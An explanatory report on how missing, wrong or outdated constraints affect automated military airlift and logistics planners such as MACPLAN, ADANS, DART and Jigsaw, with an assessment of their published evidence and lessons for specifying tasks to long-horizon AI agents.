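# Missing constraints in automated military logistics planning, and what they teach about overseeing long-horizon AI agents

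## Military logistics planners and the constraints they work under

Military logistics means getting people, equipment, fuel and spare parts to where a force needs them, when it needs them. The US armed forces have done part of this planning with software since before the 1991 Gulf War. A planner here is a program that proposes or chooses a sequence of actions and assigns resources to them. For example, a plan might specify which aircraft will carry which cargo, by which route and on which day. A constraint is a condition that the plan must meet, such as a limit on airfield parking space, crew hours or spending.

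A planning program can satisfy only the constraints that someone has entered. Specialists call a plan feasible if it meets all of those constraints, but a feasible plan can still fail in practice because of a missing condition or an outdated figure. In *Smart Planning*, Tate (1996) introduced a volume of US military planning research by describing missions with limited resources, several simultaneous objectives and frequently changing requirements. These conditions make constraints especially hard to write down. People who give long tasks to AI agents now face the same difficulty, which armed forces have dealt with for decades.

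### What the planners are for

Deployment planning decides which units and supplies must move, in what order and by what date. Airlift scheduling then assigns the load to aircraft, crews, routes and airfields. Tanker scheduling does the same for the aircraft that refuel others in flight, and an early estimate of how many tankers are needed takes only simple arithmetic. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Mobility Planning Factors* (2018), a pamphlet of formulas and averages for such estimates, gives the example of six F-15C fighters flying from Virginia to Germany. The fighters need about 380,000 pounds of fuel on the way, and one KC-135 tanker can spare about 72,000 pounds, so the crossing takes six tankers.

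Forecasting demand for parts means estimating, from past failures and planned flying, how many pumps or tyres each base will use before the next delivery. Maintenance tracking records each aircraft's faults, repairs and upcoming inspections, which show how many aircraft will be fit to fly. Both feed the airlift schedule, sometimes through a single number. *Optimization Modeling for Airlift Mobility* (Morton, Rosenthal and Lim, 1996) describes a planner built to help the US Air Force. It capped each fleet's flying at an official utilisation rate, the average number of hours an aircraft flies per day, and that one rate had to represent the combined effect of spare parts, reliability, crews and other factors. Because such a planner has no separate entry for parts, it would not show that a parts forecast was wrong.

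### The deployment database

The US military lists what must move, from where, to where and by when in its time-phased force and deployment data, or TPFDD. According to an older definition, which the Estonian dictionary portal Sõnaveeb still carries, the TPFDD for an operation plan includes the units already in place, the units to send and the order in which they should arrive, their routes and movement data, estimates of cargo and people that belong to no unit, and the transport that all of this will need.

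Each entry resembles an order with a delivery window, and an operation can have thousands of them. *MACPLAN, a Mixed-Initiative Approach to Airlift Planning*, Kissmeyer and Tallant's 1989 account of an Air Force planning aid, gives a sample entry for 30 tons of palletised cargo and 10 passengers going from airfield A to airfield B. The shipment is ready to load on day 0 and due no earlier than day 1 and no later than day 3. The receiving port cannot accept the shipment before the early date, and it must arrive by the late date to support the commander's plan.

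Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Deployment and Redeployment Operations* (2018), the commander responsible for the operation builds the database and then validates it by confirming that every record is free of errors and matches the current state of the units. US Transportation Command prepares the airlift and sealift schedules. Airlift planners determine whether there are enough aircraft and enough airfield space to move everything on the list, which validation does not check.

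The database is old but still in use. The Joint Staff offered instruction on it in a 2025 Joint Chiefs of Staff course guide, and a U.S. Marine Corps order recent enough to cite a May 2026 manual also cites the operating procedures for the planning system that holds the database.

### The five parts of a planner

Any planner consists of requirements, resources, constraints, an objective and a world model, and a single cargo flight can illustrate all five. The U.S. Air Force works through an example in which the 10th Mountain Division goes from Fort Drum, New York, to Kathmandu to help after an earthquake.

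The requirement is 800 short tons of cargo (a short ton is 2,000 pounds). The resources are 15 C-17 transport aircraft, with fresh crews waiting along the route where necessary. Some constraints apply to the aircraft and its crew: a C-17 needs 3,500 feet of runway to land, it should average no more than 12.5 flying hours a day in sustained operations, and its crew needs at least 16.5 hours of rest between duties. Another applies at Kathmandu, where ground staff can service only one wide-body aircraft at a time. Planners call this limit the airfield's capacity, or maximum on ground (MOG).

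The objective is the quantity that the planner tries to maximize or minimize. The Kathmandu example has no objective because it only calculates how long the job takes (3.8 days). Software that chose the flights would need one, and the choice of objective matters because the plan that finishes soonest may not burn the least fuel.

The world model is the data, rates and assumptions a planner uses to predict the effects of its actions. Here it consists of distances, speeds, payloads and ground times, which yield 18 flights, each reaching Kathmandu in about 26.5 hours and taking 60.4 hours for the round trip. The world model is also the part most likely to be wrong without anyone noticing. The example puts 45 tons on each C-17, but the payload table in the same pamphlet lists 65 tons for planning, which would cut the 18 flights to 13. Bulky cargo can fill an aircraft before it reaches its weight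 limit, which may explain the lower figure, but the example includes no explanation. The example also allows half an hour more on the ground at every stop than the pamphlet's table of ground times.

A planner must satisfy every hard constraint but may break a soft one for a stated penalty. In the planner that Morton and colleagues built, an aircraft's payload and floor space were hard limits and delivery dates were soft. Each ton that arrived late incurred a penalty for every day of lateness, weighted by the priority of the unit, and a ton that never arrived incurred the largest penalty.

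The researchers had a practical reason for using soft delivery dates. In a scenario resembling the Gulf War airlift, the available fleet could deliver only 67% of the equipment. If the dates had been hard, the program would have reported only that no feasible plan existed. Instead, the researchers could see that 45,000 tons bound from Germany to Riyadh did not arrive, and that the capacity of Riyadh's airfield appeared to be the critical limit. When they sent one of the two large units to Dhahran instead, deliveries rose to 85%.

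The penalties for breaking soft constraints must be consistent with each other. The daily penalty for late cargo has to be smaller than the penalty for not delivering it divided by the maximum number of days it can be late. Suppose leaving a ton behind adds 100 penalty points and cargo may arrive up to four days late. At 20 points a day, delivering the ton four days late adds 80 points, so the planner will still deliver it. At 30 points a day, it adds 120, so the plan with the lowest penalty leaves the cargo behind.

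### Which planners choose actions

"Planning software" can mean an optimiser or a simulation. An optimiser, such as Morton and colleagues' program, chooses actions by searching the possible plans for the one that scores best on the objective. A simulation plays an existing plan forward to see what happens, so it answers what Morton and colleagues call "what-if" questions rather than "what's-best" ones. It can handle more uncertainty and detail than an optimiser, down to individual aircraft, but Air Force simulations ran so slowly that analysts sometimes removed the random elements to speed them up.

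The line is less clear in practice. Kissmeyer and Tallant described an airlift simulation for which staff set only guidelines, such as keeping civilian aircraft out of a certain airfield. The program loaded cargo and moved aircraft by its own rules of thumb, then produced a detailed schedule and a record of late arrivals and bottlenecks. It made the detailed decisions within a plan that a person had outlined, and that person then had to work out why something had arrived late and what to do about it.

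Forecasting programs estimate a quantity, such as next quarter's demand for a part, but do not decide what to do about it. If a forecast is connected to a system that places orders automatically, the combined system does act. Checking programs only flag problems. One rule in MACPLAN raised a critical warning if passengers had to travel a route on which no available aircraft could carry passengers, but it did not pick another route. The difference matters to whoever is answerable for the result, because an error in a forecast or a check reaches a person first, whereas an optimiser's error is already part of the plan.

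### Four ways a constraint can fail

A constraint can go wrong before the plan exists or after it.

- Somebody leaves it out. Morton and colleagues did not count waiting aircraft against the capacity of the airfields where cargo was loaded and unloaded, so their planner could keep adding aircraft to a full parking area.
- It has the wrong value. If the same planner had rounded a round trip of under half a day down to zero days, it could have scheduled an unlimited number of missions a day on that route.
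- It was right once and is now out of date. The U.S. Air Force counted 54 KC-10 tankers in 2018 and projected 12 for 2023, so a planner still using the first figure in 2023 would count on tankers that no longer existed.
- The plan respects it and the people or machines carrying out the plan do not. Suppose a schedule allows a crew 16.5 hours of rest, and a dispatcher short of crews sends them off after twelve.

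An omitted constraint is a real condition that the planner was never given, so its plan can violate it unnoticed. Leaving one out can be a deliberate choice. Morton and colleagues knew about the waiting aircraft, but they had no separate data on parking space and reasoned that ground services would run short before parking did. They also caught the rounding problem and added constraints to correct it.

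When a constraint is omitted, wrong or outdated, the specification has failed, and people can follow the plan exactly and still break the real limit. In the case of the tired crew, the specification was sound, and the remedy is to enforce it. Software can also fail to enforce a correctly specified constraint. MACPLAN checked its constraints whenever a value in the plan changed, but one setting stored the new value with the check switched off.

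Planners cannot always tell a wrong value from an outdated one. The ground times in the Kathmandu example could be a mistake, or they could come from the 2011 edition of the pamphlet, whose tables the Air Force substantially revised in 2018. Outdated values are easy to pick up. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes how staff have to extract, reformat and import planning data by hand because it is locked in separate systems, and how it may be old by the time they use it.

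### Why a long horizon makes it worse

Errors can do more damage in a plan for a month than in a plan for one flight, because early commitments use up options. Morton and colleagues limited flying hours over the whole period rather than day by day. Five aircraft available for 20 days at 10 hours a day have a total of 1,000 hours, and the plan can use a large share of them in the first few days. If someone discovers a missing constraint in the third week, the hours that could have been used to repair the plan may be gone.

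Errors also compound. A half-hour error about one stop is trivial, but the same error at all eight stops of the round trip to Kathmandu adds up to four hours, and any delay carries over to the aircraft's next trip. At an airfield that can service only one aircraft at a time, a late arrival can also delay the aircraft behind it.

Planners also get feedback late. In the Gulf War scenario, after the switch to Dhahran, no significant shortfall in deliveries appeared until Day 16 of 30. Someone watching the deliveries would have concluded that the fleet was large enough for the first two weeks, a conclusion Morton and colleagues warn against. Every available aircraft was in full use from Day 1 to Day 11, and a few more in that period would have allowed earlier deliveries and a smaller shortfall later. In the last ten days aircraft and airfield space were no longer scarce, but by then it was too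 late to deliver the cargo left behind.

### General-purpose agents

*Sapien* (2026) defines an AI agent as a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) paired with tools, which are functions that gather information, such as reading an email, or change something in the outside world, such as making a bank transfer. A controlling program runs the model and tools in a loop. At each step, it gives the model the task and the history of tool calls and results, and the model either calls another tool or ends the task. A general-purpose agent carries out many kinds of tasks, over many steps, from instructions in ordinary language. Muse and Gemini Spark are commercial examples, and OpenClaw is an open-source one.

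Other definitions of an agent add to this. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) includes memory and a planning module that breaks a goal into steps. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) includes persistent objectives, explicit human oversight and operational constraints. Oversight and constraints seem better as aims than as parts of the definition, since a system that acts through its tools without any constraints is still an agent.

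An agent has all five parts of a planner, but they are harder to find. A typed request of a sentence or two may have to serve as the requirement, the objective and the list of constraints. Much of the world model is inside the language model, where nobody can look up a ground time and correct it.

The main difference, though, is in the actions the planner and the agent can take. Morton and colleagues fixed their planner's choices in advance: how many missions to fly and how much to carry for each unit, aircraft type, route and day, plus a few variables for aircraft that wait, return or leave the operation. Analysts even entered the routes by hand. A sample problem had 11,516 of these variables, and the planner could not add to them. A general-purpose agent has no such fixed list. It may have few tools, but a tool that sends messages or runs commands accepts almost any text, and each text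 is a different action. With a constraint missing, the airlift planner could overfill a parking area, but it could not charter a ship, write to the receiving unit or change the delivery date in the database, so nobody had to think of forbidding those actions.

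## Which automated planners were used in the field, and with what results

Morton and colleagues' airlift planner could choose only from a list that analysts had fixed in advance. Several of the systems that armed forces used made even fewer choices. They checked or simulated a plan that staff had drawn up, and the staff then changed the plan.

Most published results for these systems are planning times. Faster planning is valuable in a crisis, but it does not show that the plan was better or that the cargo arrived sooner. Most of the figures also come from the people who built or paid for the software.

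### MACPLAN

Before 1989, staff at the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command planned mostly on paper. They read printed reports, marked airfields on a map and drew routes on charts. Then they typed the plan into a mainframe and waited for a simulation to run. The simulation did not first check whether a plan made sense, so it ran even impossible ones. Its reports were cryptic, and staff usually had to revise and rerun a plan many times.

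MACPLAN was meant to catch mistakes before the plan reached that simulation. Kissmeyer and Tallant, who worked at MITRE, the company that built MACPLAN, write that it drew direct routes between groups of airfields and showed in red any leg that was too long for some of the aircraft. When a user picked a region on the map, the program added suitable airfields there as stopovers. It also compared the available aircraft with the load over time, estimated the workload at each airfield and ran a rough simulation of its own to find bottlenecks.

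People made the main choices. They decided which airfields to use for refuelling, how many aircraft to take from each operator and where civilian aircraft could go. They could type an instruction such as "Disallow C-5s at airfield A." The result was a set of guidelines, which the old simulation still turned into a detailed schedule. MITRE aimed for a feasible plan rather than the best one.

After working staff had evaluated the program for six months, Kissmeyer and Tallant reported that plans took roughly a tenth as long to produce and needed only one or two runs of the long simulation. Staff often said they would have overlooked important details without the program. New staff learned the job faster, which mattered because people tended to move to another assignment at about the time they became good at this one.

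A tenfold gain is believable if most of the old planning time went to repeated simulation runs. But Kissmeyer and Tallant do not say how many plans they timed, how long planning took before and after, or whether the plans were equally difficult. They also did not compare the quality of the finished plans.

If a plan included an airfield that was not in MACPLAN's data, the program accepted it with default values and let the user enter the real ones later. This saved time, but until someone entered the real values, the program checked the plan against the defaults.

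### ADANS and the Gulf War airlift

The Airlift Deployment Analysis System (ADANS) scheduled individual missions, which MACPLAN had left to the simulation. The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory began work on it in 1986 and expected to finish in 1992 (Loffman and Truett, 1990, *Quality Assurance (QA) plan for the Airlift Deployment Analysis System (ADANS)*). ADANS was still incomplete when the airlift to the Persian Gulf began on 7 August 1990.

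According to *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift*, a 1992 account of ADANS, a typical airlift mission took three days, visited at least seven airfields, burned almost a million pounds of fuel and cost $280,000. Each mission needed an aircraft, crews and ground support in the right places at the right times.

Solanki and Southworth (1991) formulated the same command's rescheduling problem mathematically. When a load or an aircraft changes, the scheduler must find new routes and times that still fit each load's time window and each airfield's capacity. People at US Central Command, the headquarters running the operation, still decided what should move first.

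ADANS arrived in time for only part of the airlift. According to the 1992 account, the project supplied working tools within three months for managing cargo and aircraft data, scheduling missions, analysing the schedule and sending it to the command's units around the world. If the three months began with the airlift, the tools were ready in early November. By then, about a third of the missions in the first seven months (4,881 of 14,846) had already flown.

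Those counts come from Lund, Berg and Replogle's *An Assessment of Strategic Airlift Operational Efficiency*, a RAND study for the Air Force. They found that staff did all the scheduling by hand in the first weeks because requirements changed faster than the joint planning system could handle. In mid-August the command had to halt the fleet for 12 hours to find out where its aircraft were and where they were going. It then began assigning arrival slots so that aircraft would not reach the Gulf before there was room to park them.

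Staff kept rescheduling by hand for at least the first few months. Automated systems could not meet the deadlines, and their data were often unreliable. Extra staff at the command phoned units directly to find out what needed to move, sometimes calling a dozen people at one base before finding someone who might know. Lund and colleagues judged this direct contact critical to the operation and recommended making it official.

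By August 1991 the airlift had flown more than 25,000 missions and carried 966,000 passengers and 774,000 tons of cargo. The 1992 account also gives an average of more than 100 missions a day during Desert Storm, the combat phase in January and February 1991. Lund and colleagues' monthly counts agree closely, at about 101 a day in January and 100 in February.

These totals don't measure what ADANS contributed. The number of missions nearly doubled between November and December, from 1,391 to 2,642, soon after the tools were probably ready. But a second phase of the deployment had begun on 9 November, so there was much more to move, including large numbers of troops from Europe. The Air Force also called up more of its reserve crews as the operation went on. Lund and colleagues tried to work out how much each limit had held back the airlift, but could not because too many of the limits overlapped.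 The effect of a new scheduler would be hard to isolate for the same reason.

The fleet's shortfalls can't be used to judge how well ADANS worked either, because poor planning was only one of their causes. The C-5, the largest US transport aircraft, flew an average of 5.7 hours a day, against a planned 9 hours for sustained operations. The smaller C-141 flew 7 hours against a planned 10. The average mission ran 10.5 hours late. Other causes included maintenance faults, slow loading, a shortage of airfields, the late call-up of reserves, and the lack of a base near the Gulf where one crew could hand over to another. Lund and colleagues estimated that the lack of such a base could alone explain a 20 to 25% loss in performance.

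Oak Ridge has made a stronger claim for its own system. *Defense Transportation and Logistics Research*, an article in the laboratory's magazine, *ORNL Review*, says ADANS enabled the Air Force to deploy troops and equipment "more rapidly and more efficiently than had been done before". The article does not identify the earlier operation used for comparison. Lund and colleagues found that the Gulf airlift moved ten times as many ton-miles a day as the Berlin Airlift and four times as many as the 1973 airlift to Israel. (A ton-mile is one ton carried one mile.) Because those ratios reflect the aircraft, crews and money the United States committed, they do not measure how much worse the Gulf airlift would have done with manual scheduling.

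The best evidence for ADANS is that the Air Force kept using it. The same article lists later deployments to Somalia, Haiti, Rwanda, Bosnia and Kosovo. The National Transportation Research Center, where the Oak Ridge team later worked, records that the system was extended to air refuelling under a new name, CAMPS. A scheduler used in so many operations was probably useful, though organisations sometimes keep poor software because it is hard to replace.

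### DART

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, was used at an earlier stage of planning than ADANS. It helped staff edit a deployment database and check whether the available transport could carry out the deployment.

DARPA (called ARPA for part of this period), the US Defense Department's research agency, had intended DART as a testbed for new planning methods. Then US Transportation Command had urgent planning needs during Desert Shield, the build-up before the Gulf War. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) describes an intensive development effort in the autumn of 1990. The command's concept for using DART is dated 30 October, and the first test plan, test report and user manual are all dated 16 November. Transportation Command and US European Command used DART that winter.

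A DART user imported a deployment database, edited its records, and set the number of aircraft and ships, their characteristics and the capacity of the ports. The user then ran a simulation with either RAPIDSIM, an existing model of long-distance deployments, or a variation of it called PFE. DART displayed the results on maps and graphs, which showed when forces would arrive and how each port's workload compared with its capacity. If something arrived late, the user changed the plan and ran the simulation again.

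DART answered "what-if" questions and left the choice of plan to its users. Berliner and colleagues acknowledge that other systems already performed all of its major functions in some form. DART was new in combining them on a workstation in the user's own office, with a modern database and a graphical display. On the older systems, creating or changing a deployment database often took longer than the crisis it was meant for.

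DART's best-known result is a shorter wait between running a simulation and being able to change the plan in response. Berliner and colleagues write that this often took days with the old tools and now took minutes. They credit "new systems", naming both DART and JFAST, a separate transport model. In that passage they mention no particular operation or timed trial. All three worked for organisations involved in the project.

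Even so, the improvement is plausible. Staff had depended on a central computer and a set of unconnected programs, and moving the whole cycle to one desk could easily save days. The figure covers only one cycle of simulation and revision, not the time to complete a plan or deliver a force. Berliner and colleagues expected the main limit to become how well staff could use the tools. They also thought easier access to the data might show that it needed to be more accurate.

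*The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), by BBN, the technology contractor that led DART's development, confirms that an initial version of DART supported transport planning during the Gulf War. The same research programme then produced SOCAP, which could generate plans, and TARGET, which helped groups of people plan together. BBN describes both as demonstrations. DART, the only one of the three with a wartime record, left the choosing to people.

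### Did DART repay 30 years of AI research?

People often cite DART as proof that artificial intelligence research pays for itself. *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, published by the US Commerce Department in 1994, says that this one application had "reportedly more than offset" all the money ARPA had put into AI research in the previous 30 years. The department did not say who had reported this, and the passage contains no estimate of the savings or the spending.

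Two years later, Tate repeated the claim, citing the Commerce Department, but now said DART had paid back all US government investment in AI over 30 years, not just ARPA's share. Tate also dropped the word "reportedly" and again gave no calculation. The second version is therefore a broader and more confident restatement of the first, not independent support for it.

The savings required can be roughly estimated. The Commerce Department put the Defense Department's spending on AI research at about $125 million a year between 1989 and 1994. Eight years at that rate would cost $1 billion, which can stand in for ARPA's unknown 30-year total. To save $1 billion at $280,000 a mission, DART would have had to make about 3,600 airlift missions unnecessary. The whole airlift flew 9,965 missions from November to February, so this would have meant avoiding more than one mission for every three flown.

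Savings could also have come from ships or staff time, and nobody can rule out a large benefit from getting forces into place sooner. That benefit is hard to price, and neither the Commerce Department nor Tate tried. It would be easier to believe the smaller claim that DART repaid the cost of the planning research programme that produced it. Tate puts that cost at some $66 million over three phases, which avoiding about 240 missions would have covered.

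It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from AI. Berliner and colleagues list DART's main improvements as faster workstations, a relational database, a graphical interface, an open design and integrated tools. Tate describes DART as a product of advanced planning research. Both may be right, but anyone crediting AI research with the entire saving would need to separate the effect of the planning methods from that of the new computers.

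Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, does not seem to have regarded DART as a highlight. In an interview for DARPA (2007), he talked about the agency's contributions to the Gulf War, including a device built in ten days to stop US forces firing on their own vehicles, and did not mention DART. An interview from memory 16 years later is weak evidence, but a project that had repaid the agency's entire investment in AI would have been obvious to mention.

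The Commerce Department also reported that a narrower tool, the Automated Airload Planning System, cut the time to produce and modify loading plans from about a week to about an hour. Users placed pictures of trucks, helicopters and other cargo inside a picture of an aircraft, and the program used each item's shape and weight to keep the aircraft in balance. Here, too, there is no description of how anyone measured the change. But an independent test would be fairly simple, because the task is the same before and after the tool's introduction and the program checks a physical condition that is easy to define.

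### The Advanced Logistics Project

DARPA later addressed the whole supply system in its Advanced Logistics Project. Pigaty (2003), in *The DARPA advanced logistics project*, expected the next generation of logistics products to be information systems that worked across huge databases in many places, tracking supplies and planning from the supplies' current status. This was more ambitious than DART, whose users imported a database and worked on a copy.

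Like SOCAP and TARGET, the project counts as research, since there is no evidence that a military command relied on it in an operation. Such research can show that a method works on realistic data, but not how staff would use it under pressure or respond to wrong data, which were the problems in the Gulf War airlift.

### Jigsaw

The US Air Force has used a tool called Jigsaw to plan air refuelling since 2017. The first version automated the arithmetic, but staff still matched tankers to the aircraft that needed fuel.

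The six fighters flying from Virginia to Germany show the difference between the two tasks. The arithmetic gives six tankers, which together can spare about 52,000 pounds more fuel than the fighters need. The matching task is to find another aircraft that needs fuel, is in the right area at the right time, and can refuel from that type of tanker. A good match may mean one fewer tanker has to fly.

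Automating the arithmetic saves staff time directly, but it can save fuel only indirectly, by giving people time to try more combinations and showing them at once whether a combination works. Any fuel savings from the first version of Jigsaw are therefore partly due to the people who did the matching.

Published figures for Jigsaw's planning time and fuel savings differ, but they could all be correct. Planning time can mean elapsed hours or the total hours worked by everyone on the team, and it may or may not include changes made after the first draft of a day's plan. Dollar savings depend on the price of fuel, and weekly savings depend on how many aircraft flew that week. Later versions of the tool may also do more than the first.

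The fuel figure also depends on an estimate of how much the tankers would have burned under a plan that staff never made. In a fair comparison, two teams, one with Jigsaw and one without, would plan for the same day's refuelling requests, and analysts would compare the number of tanker flights. Otherwise, a quiet month with Jigsaw could look like a saving over a busy month without it.

NATO has also used Jigsaw. This is evidence that the tool is useful outside the organisation that developed it, but it is not a measurement of the tool's effect.

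### Transportation Command in the 2026 Iran war

The most recent case is US Transportation Command's use of AI in the 2026 Iran war. The figure most often linked to it is 33 applications in the first two weeks.

That number shows how widely the command was using AI, but not how much planning the AI did, because it counts very different tools together. A summariser condenses a stack of movement reports into a page. It can mislead its reader by leaving out a closed runway, but the reader still decides what to do. A planner proposes which aircraft should carry which load. Someone would have to sort the 33 applications one by one to find out how many were planners.

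The count doesn't measure results either. To measure them, the command would need to compare something like late deliveries, empty cargo space or staff hours with and without the tools. The first two weeks of a war are a poor time for this comparison, because the workload and priorities are changing at the same time as the software.

### How strong the evidence is

In the table, "weak" means the main result is a builder's or sponsor's statement, or a bare count, with no measured baseline. "Moderate" means there is good evidence of sustained use but no measurement of the system's own effect. "Strong" would mean an independent comparison with a stated baseline, which none of these systems has.

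| System | What the software did | What people decided | Main result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPLAN (1989) | Suggested routes, checked plans | Airfields, aircraft, routing rules | Plans about ten times faster, from Kissmeyer and Tallant | Weak |
| ADANS (from 1990) | Scheduled missions | Priorities; many early changes by hand | Use in the Gulf War and at least five later deployments, from ORNL Review | Moderate for use, weak for effect |
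| DART (from 1990) | Edited databases, simulated plans | The plan itself | Turnaround cut from days to minutes, shared with JFAST, from Berliner and colleagues | Moderate for use, weak for effect |
| Advanced Logistics Project | Research on planning from live supply data | Not applicable | No evidence of service use | Research only |
| Jigsaw (from 2017) | At first, refuelling arithmetic | Which tanker met which receiver | Differing figures for time and fuel | Moderate for use, weak for savings |
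| Transportation Command's tools (2026) | A mixture of functions | Varied by tool | 33 applications in two weeks | Weak |

The published record would favor successful systems even if no individual report exaggerated, because builders and sponsors write about systems that reached the field and pleased somebody. A tool that staff tried for a month and abandoned is much less likely to be written up. Builders and sponsors usually report planning time, which they can observe while the software is being introduced.

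Auditors have the opposite bias. They tend to investigate after something has gone wrong, as they did with supply forecasts for the Iraq war and with ALIS, the F-35 fighter's maintenance and supply system. They look for shortages, delays and wasted money, so they have little reason to examine a planner that works.

Reports of faster planning and reports of flawed plans can both be accurate, because they measure different things. A program can cut planning from days to minutes and still produce plans that overfill an airfield. The published successes and failures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, since nobody knows how many systems went unreported.

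Lund and colleagues' study is the most useful single source on the Gulf War. It documents poor performance in detail, even though the Air Force paid for it, and its figures come from records of individual missions rather than a software developer's memory. However, it covered the whole airlift and could not isolate the contribution of any one program.

Evidence from outside the United States is scarce and often doesn't isolate the effects of automated planners. Britain's National Audit Office, for example, examines how well the armed forces manage supplies and spend money. Its auditors can find that equipment arrived late or that nobody knew where it was, but they can't tell whether a particular planner made things better or worse unless they also know how the same work went without it.

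Military staff left no record of how long planning took, how often plans failed or how many corrections people made before MACPLAN, ADANS or DART was introduced, and such a record is almost impossible to reconstruct afterwards. Someone introducing a planning agent today can avoid this gap with little effort by recording the same things before the agent starts.

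## Writing down the constraints

A constraint can enter a planner as a formula, a number in a data table, or a setting that a user chooses for a single run. THRUPUT II, the airlift planner that Morton and colleagues introduced, uses all three. *Application and Extension of the Thruput II Optimization Model for Airlift Mobility* (Rosenthal, 1997) sorts the planner's formulas into five groups, which match deliveries to the deployment list, keep count of the aircraft, limit what each aircraft can hold, cap flying hours, and restrict how many aircraft pass through each airfield in a day. Data tables supply the payloads, ground times and airfield capacities. A user can also bar a type of aircraft from a route, for instance to keep civilian airliners out of military airfields.

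Someone has to supply each of these constraints, and omitting one can affect more than a single airlift. THRUPUT II provided inputs to the Defense Department board that reviewed the C-17 in November 1995, so a missing constraint could have affected which aircraft the United States bought.

### Why constraints go missing

People often leave out a constraint because everyone who does the job takes it for granted. MIT AeroAstro's *US Air Force pilots get an artificial intelligence assist with scheduling aircrews* describes a program that assigns C-17 crews to flights. Squadrons built these schedules on whiteboards and spreadsheets until 2019, and then in a tool called Puckboard that did no optimising. The new program decides whether to assign each pilot to each event, and searches for the schedule with the best total score on qualities such as progress in training.

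The developers could easily program a limit on how many hours a pilot may fly in a day. But schedulers also know which pilots don't get along, and which pilots' strengths make up for another's weaknesses. The developers learned about such things by showing pilots the program's schedules and asking what they liked, disliked and would change.

Some of this knowledge is unspoken but easy to encode. Once a scheduler mentions that two pilots clash, a programmer can add a rule that keeps them apart. Other knowledge is hard to formalise even after someone explains it. For example, whether two pilots complement each other depends on the flight, and squadrons are unlikely to keep a table of each pilot's weaknesses.

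The program may make this gap worse because one of its goals is to avoid putting highly qualified people on flights that don't need them. That would tend to produce crews who only just meet the requirements, and who flies with whom matters most for those crews. The developers left a person to accept or reject each schedule, and the program also learns from those decisions, a method discussed again under overrides. MIT AeroAstro wrote its account before the program reached its nearly 7,600 intended users and gives no measured results, so it is unclear from this case how many of the unspoken constraints the interviews caught.

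A constraint can also be missing from one office's planner even though people in another office know it well. RAND (1999) reviewed a decade of American airlift studies and found that two of the analysts' main inputs, ground times and airfield capacities, came from at least partly separate work, perhaps even from different organisations. The two depend on each other, because an airfield with few fuel trucks takes longer to service each aircraft and so can service fewer in a day.

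A 1989 study for the Defense Department treated parking at the destination as the only possible limit on the airlift and assumed that the airfields for loading, refuelling on the way and servicing afterwards would always have enough room. Studies dated 1992 and 1994 included the refuelling stops and found them adequate. Air Mobility Command, the Air Force command that runs airlift, then estimated that shortages at the European stops would cut deliveries by roughly 20% in a 1996 scenario for a war in Southwest Asia. RAND reached a similar figure for the same scenario with different models.

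The later 20% estimate may not apply to the 1989 study, which dealt with a different war, a Soviet invasion of Iran followed by an attack on Western Europe, but it does show how large an effect one assumption can hide. RAND also found that using the Air Force's standard ground times overstated deliveries by 12 to 13%, compared with using times RAND had estimated for each kind of stop. RAND's *Understanding Airfield Capacity for Airlift Operations* recommends that planners estimate capacity and ground time for each stopover instead of using standard figures. RAND had an interest in this recommendation because it had developed a model for making such estimates, but Air Mobility Command's own 20% estimate supports the general point.

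Sometimes developers know about a constraint but leave it out because the computer would take too long. Rosenthal lists THRUPUT II's "sacrifices of realism", which the developers made because they lacked data or needed to keep the problem solvable. The program treats ground times as fixed, lumps airfields together and allows fractions of a flight. It also leaves out air refuelling, crews, short flights within the war zone and ground transport. Even with these simplifications, it would have had millions of variables if the developers had not first removed the unnecessary ones.

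Automated planners can leave out fewer such constraints as computers and methods improve. *Optimizing Military Airlift* describes a later planner that includes air refuelling, shuttle flights and limits on crews. *Optimizing Intratheater Military Airlift in Iraq and Afghanistan* (2013) describes another, in use since 2006, that keeps within crew duty periods and each airfield's ability to handle and fuel each type of aircraft.

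ARTIV, a newer planning tool for Air Mobility Command, shows the same trade-off under a strict time limit. Breaking Defense's *Air Mobility Command tries AI to speed up airlift planning* reported in August 2024 that a run took five to ten minutes, a figure from Paul Selva, a retired general and co-founder of the tool's maker, DEFCON AI. ARTIV uses conventional optimisation to choose aircraft, crews, routes and bases. An optional second stage estimates how an enemy might disrupt the plan and recommends backups.

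ARTIV left out trucks, trains and cargo ships. DEFCON AI was working on adding them, but they require much more computation, and Selva said the engineers were still struggling to stay under ten minutes. The tool could therefore produce a sound plan for flying cargo to an airfield that had no trucks to move it onward. This scope is reasonable for staff who need only an airlift plan, but it omits a constraint when someone treats the arrival time at the airfield as the time the unit will have its equipment.

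The ten-minute limit has a benefit. Selva said that a proper calculation by hand takes hours at best and usually days, and that a crisis is often under way before the planners finish. A fast plan that leaves out trucks may be more useful than a complete plan that comes too late, provided its users know about the omission.

### An example with two airfields

An invented example shows how a missing constraint affects an optimiser. Sixty aircraft carry 40 tons each. A round trip takes three days to a near airfield or four days to a far one. The near airfield has four parking spots, and each aircraft occupies a spot for six hours, so each spot can take four aircraft a day and the airfield can take 16.

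Suppose nobody has entered the parking limit into the planner. An aircraft delivers 40 tons every three days on the near route, or 13.3 tons a day, compared with 10 tons a day on the far route. The planner therefore assigns all 60 aircraft to the near airfield and predicts 20 arrivals and 800 tons a day.

Only 16 aircraft can park each day, so 640 tons arrive daily. With 60 aircraft in the cycle and 16 arrivals a day, each trip takes 60 ÷ 16 = 3.75 days. The extra three-quarters of a day is 18 hours of waiting. At any moment, 12 aircraft must wait somewhere other than the four parking spots.

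The best plan sends 48 aircraft to the near airfield, which gives exactly 16 arrivals a day. The other 12 fly to the far airfield and add three more. Those 19 arrivals deliver 760 tons.

| Aircraft on the near route | Tons a day predicted without the parking limit | Tons a day delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 30 | 700 | 700 |
| 48 | 760 | 760 |
| 54 | 780 | 700 |
| 60 | 800 | 640 |

Only 12 of the 61 ways to divide 60 aircraft between the two routes break the parking limit, so a random choice would break it about one time in five. The optimiser always chooses the division that exceeds the limit by the most, because each aircraft it moves to the near route adds 3.3 tons to the predicted delivery and nothing in its formulas offsets that gain. An even split, which requires no software, would deliver 60 tons a day more than the optimiser's plan.

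The missing constraint fits on one line:

arrivals per day × hours on the ground per visit ≤ parking spots × hours open per day

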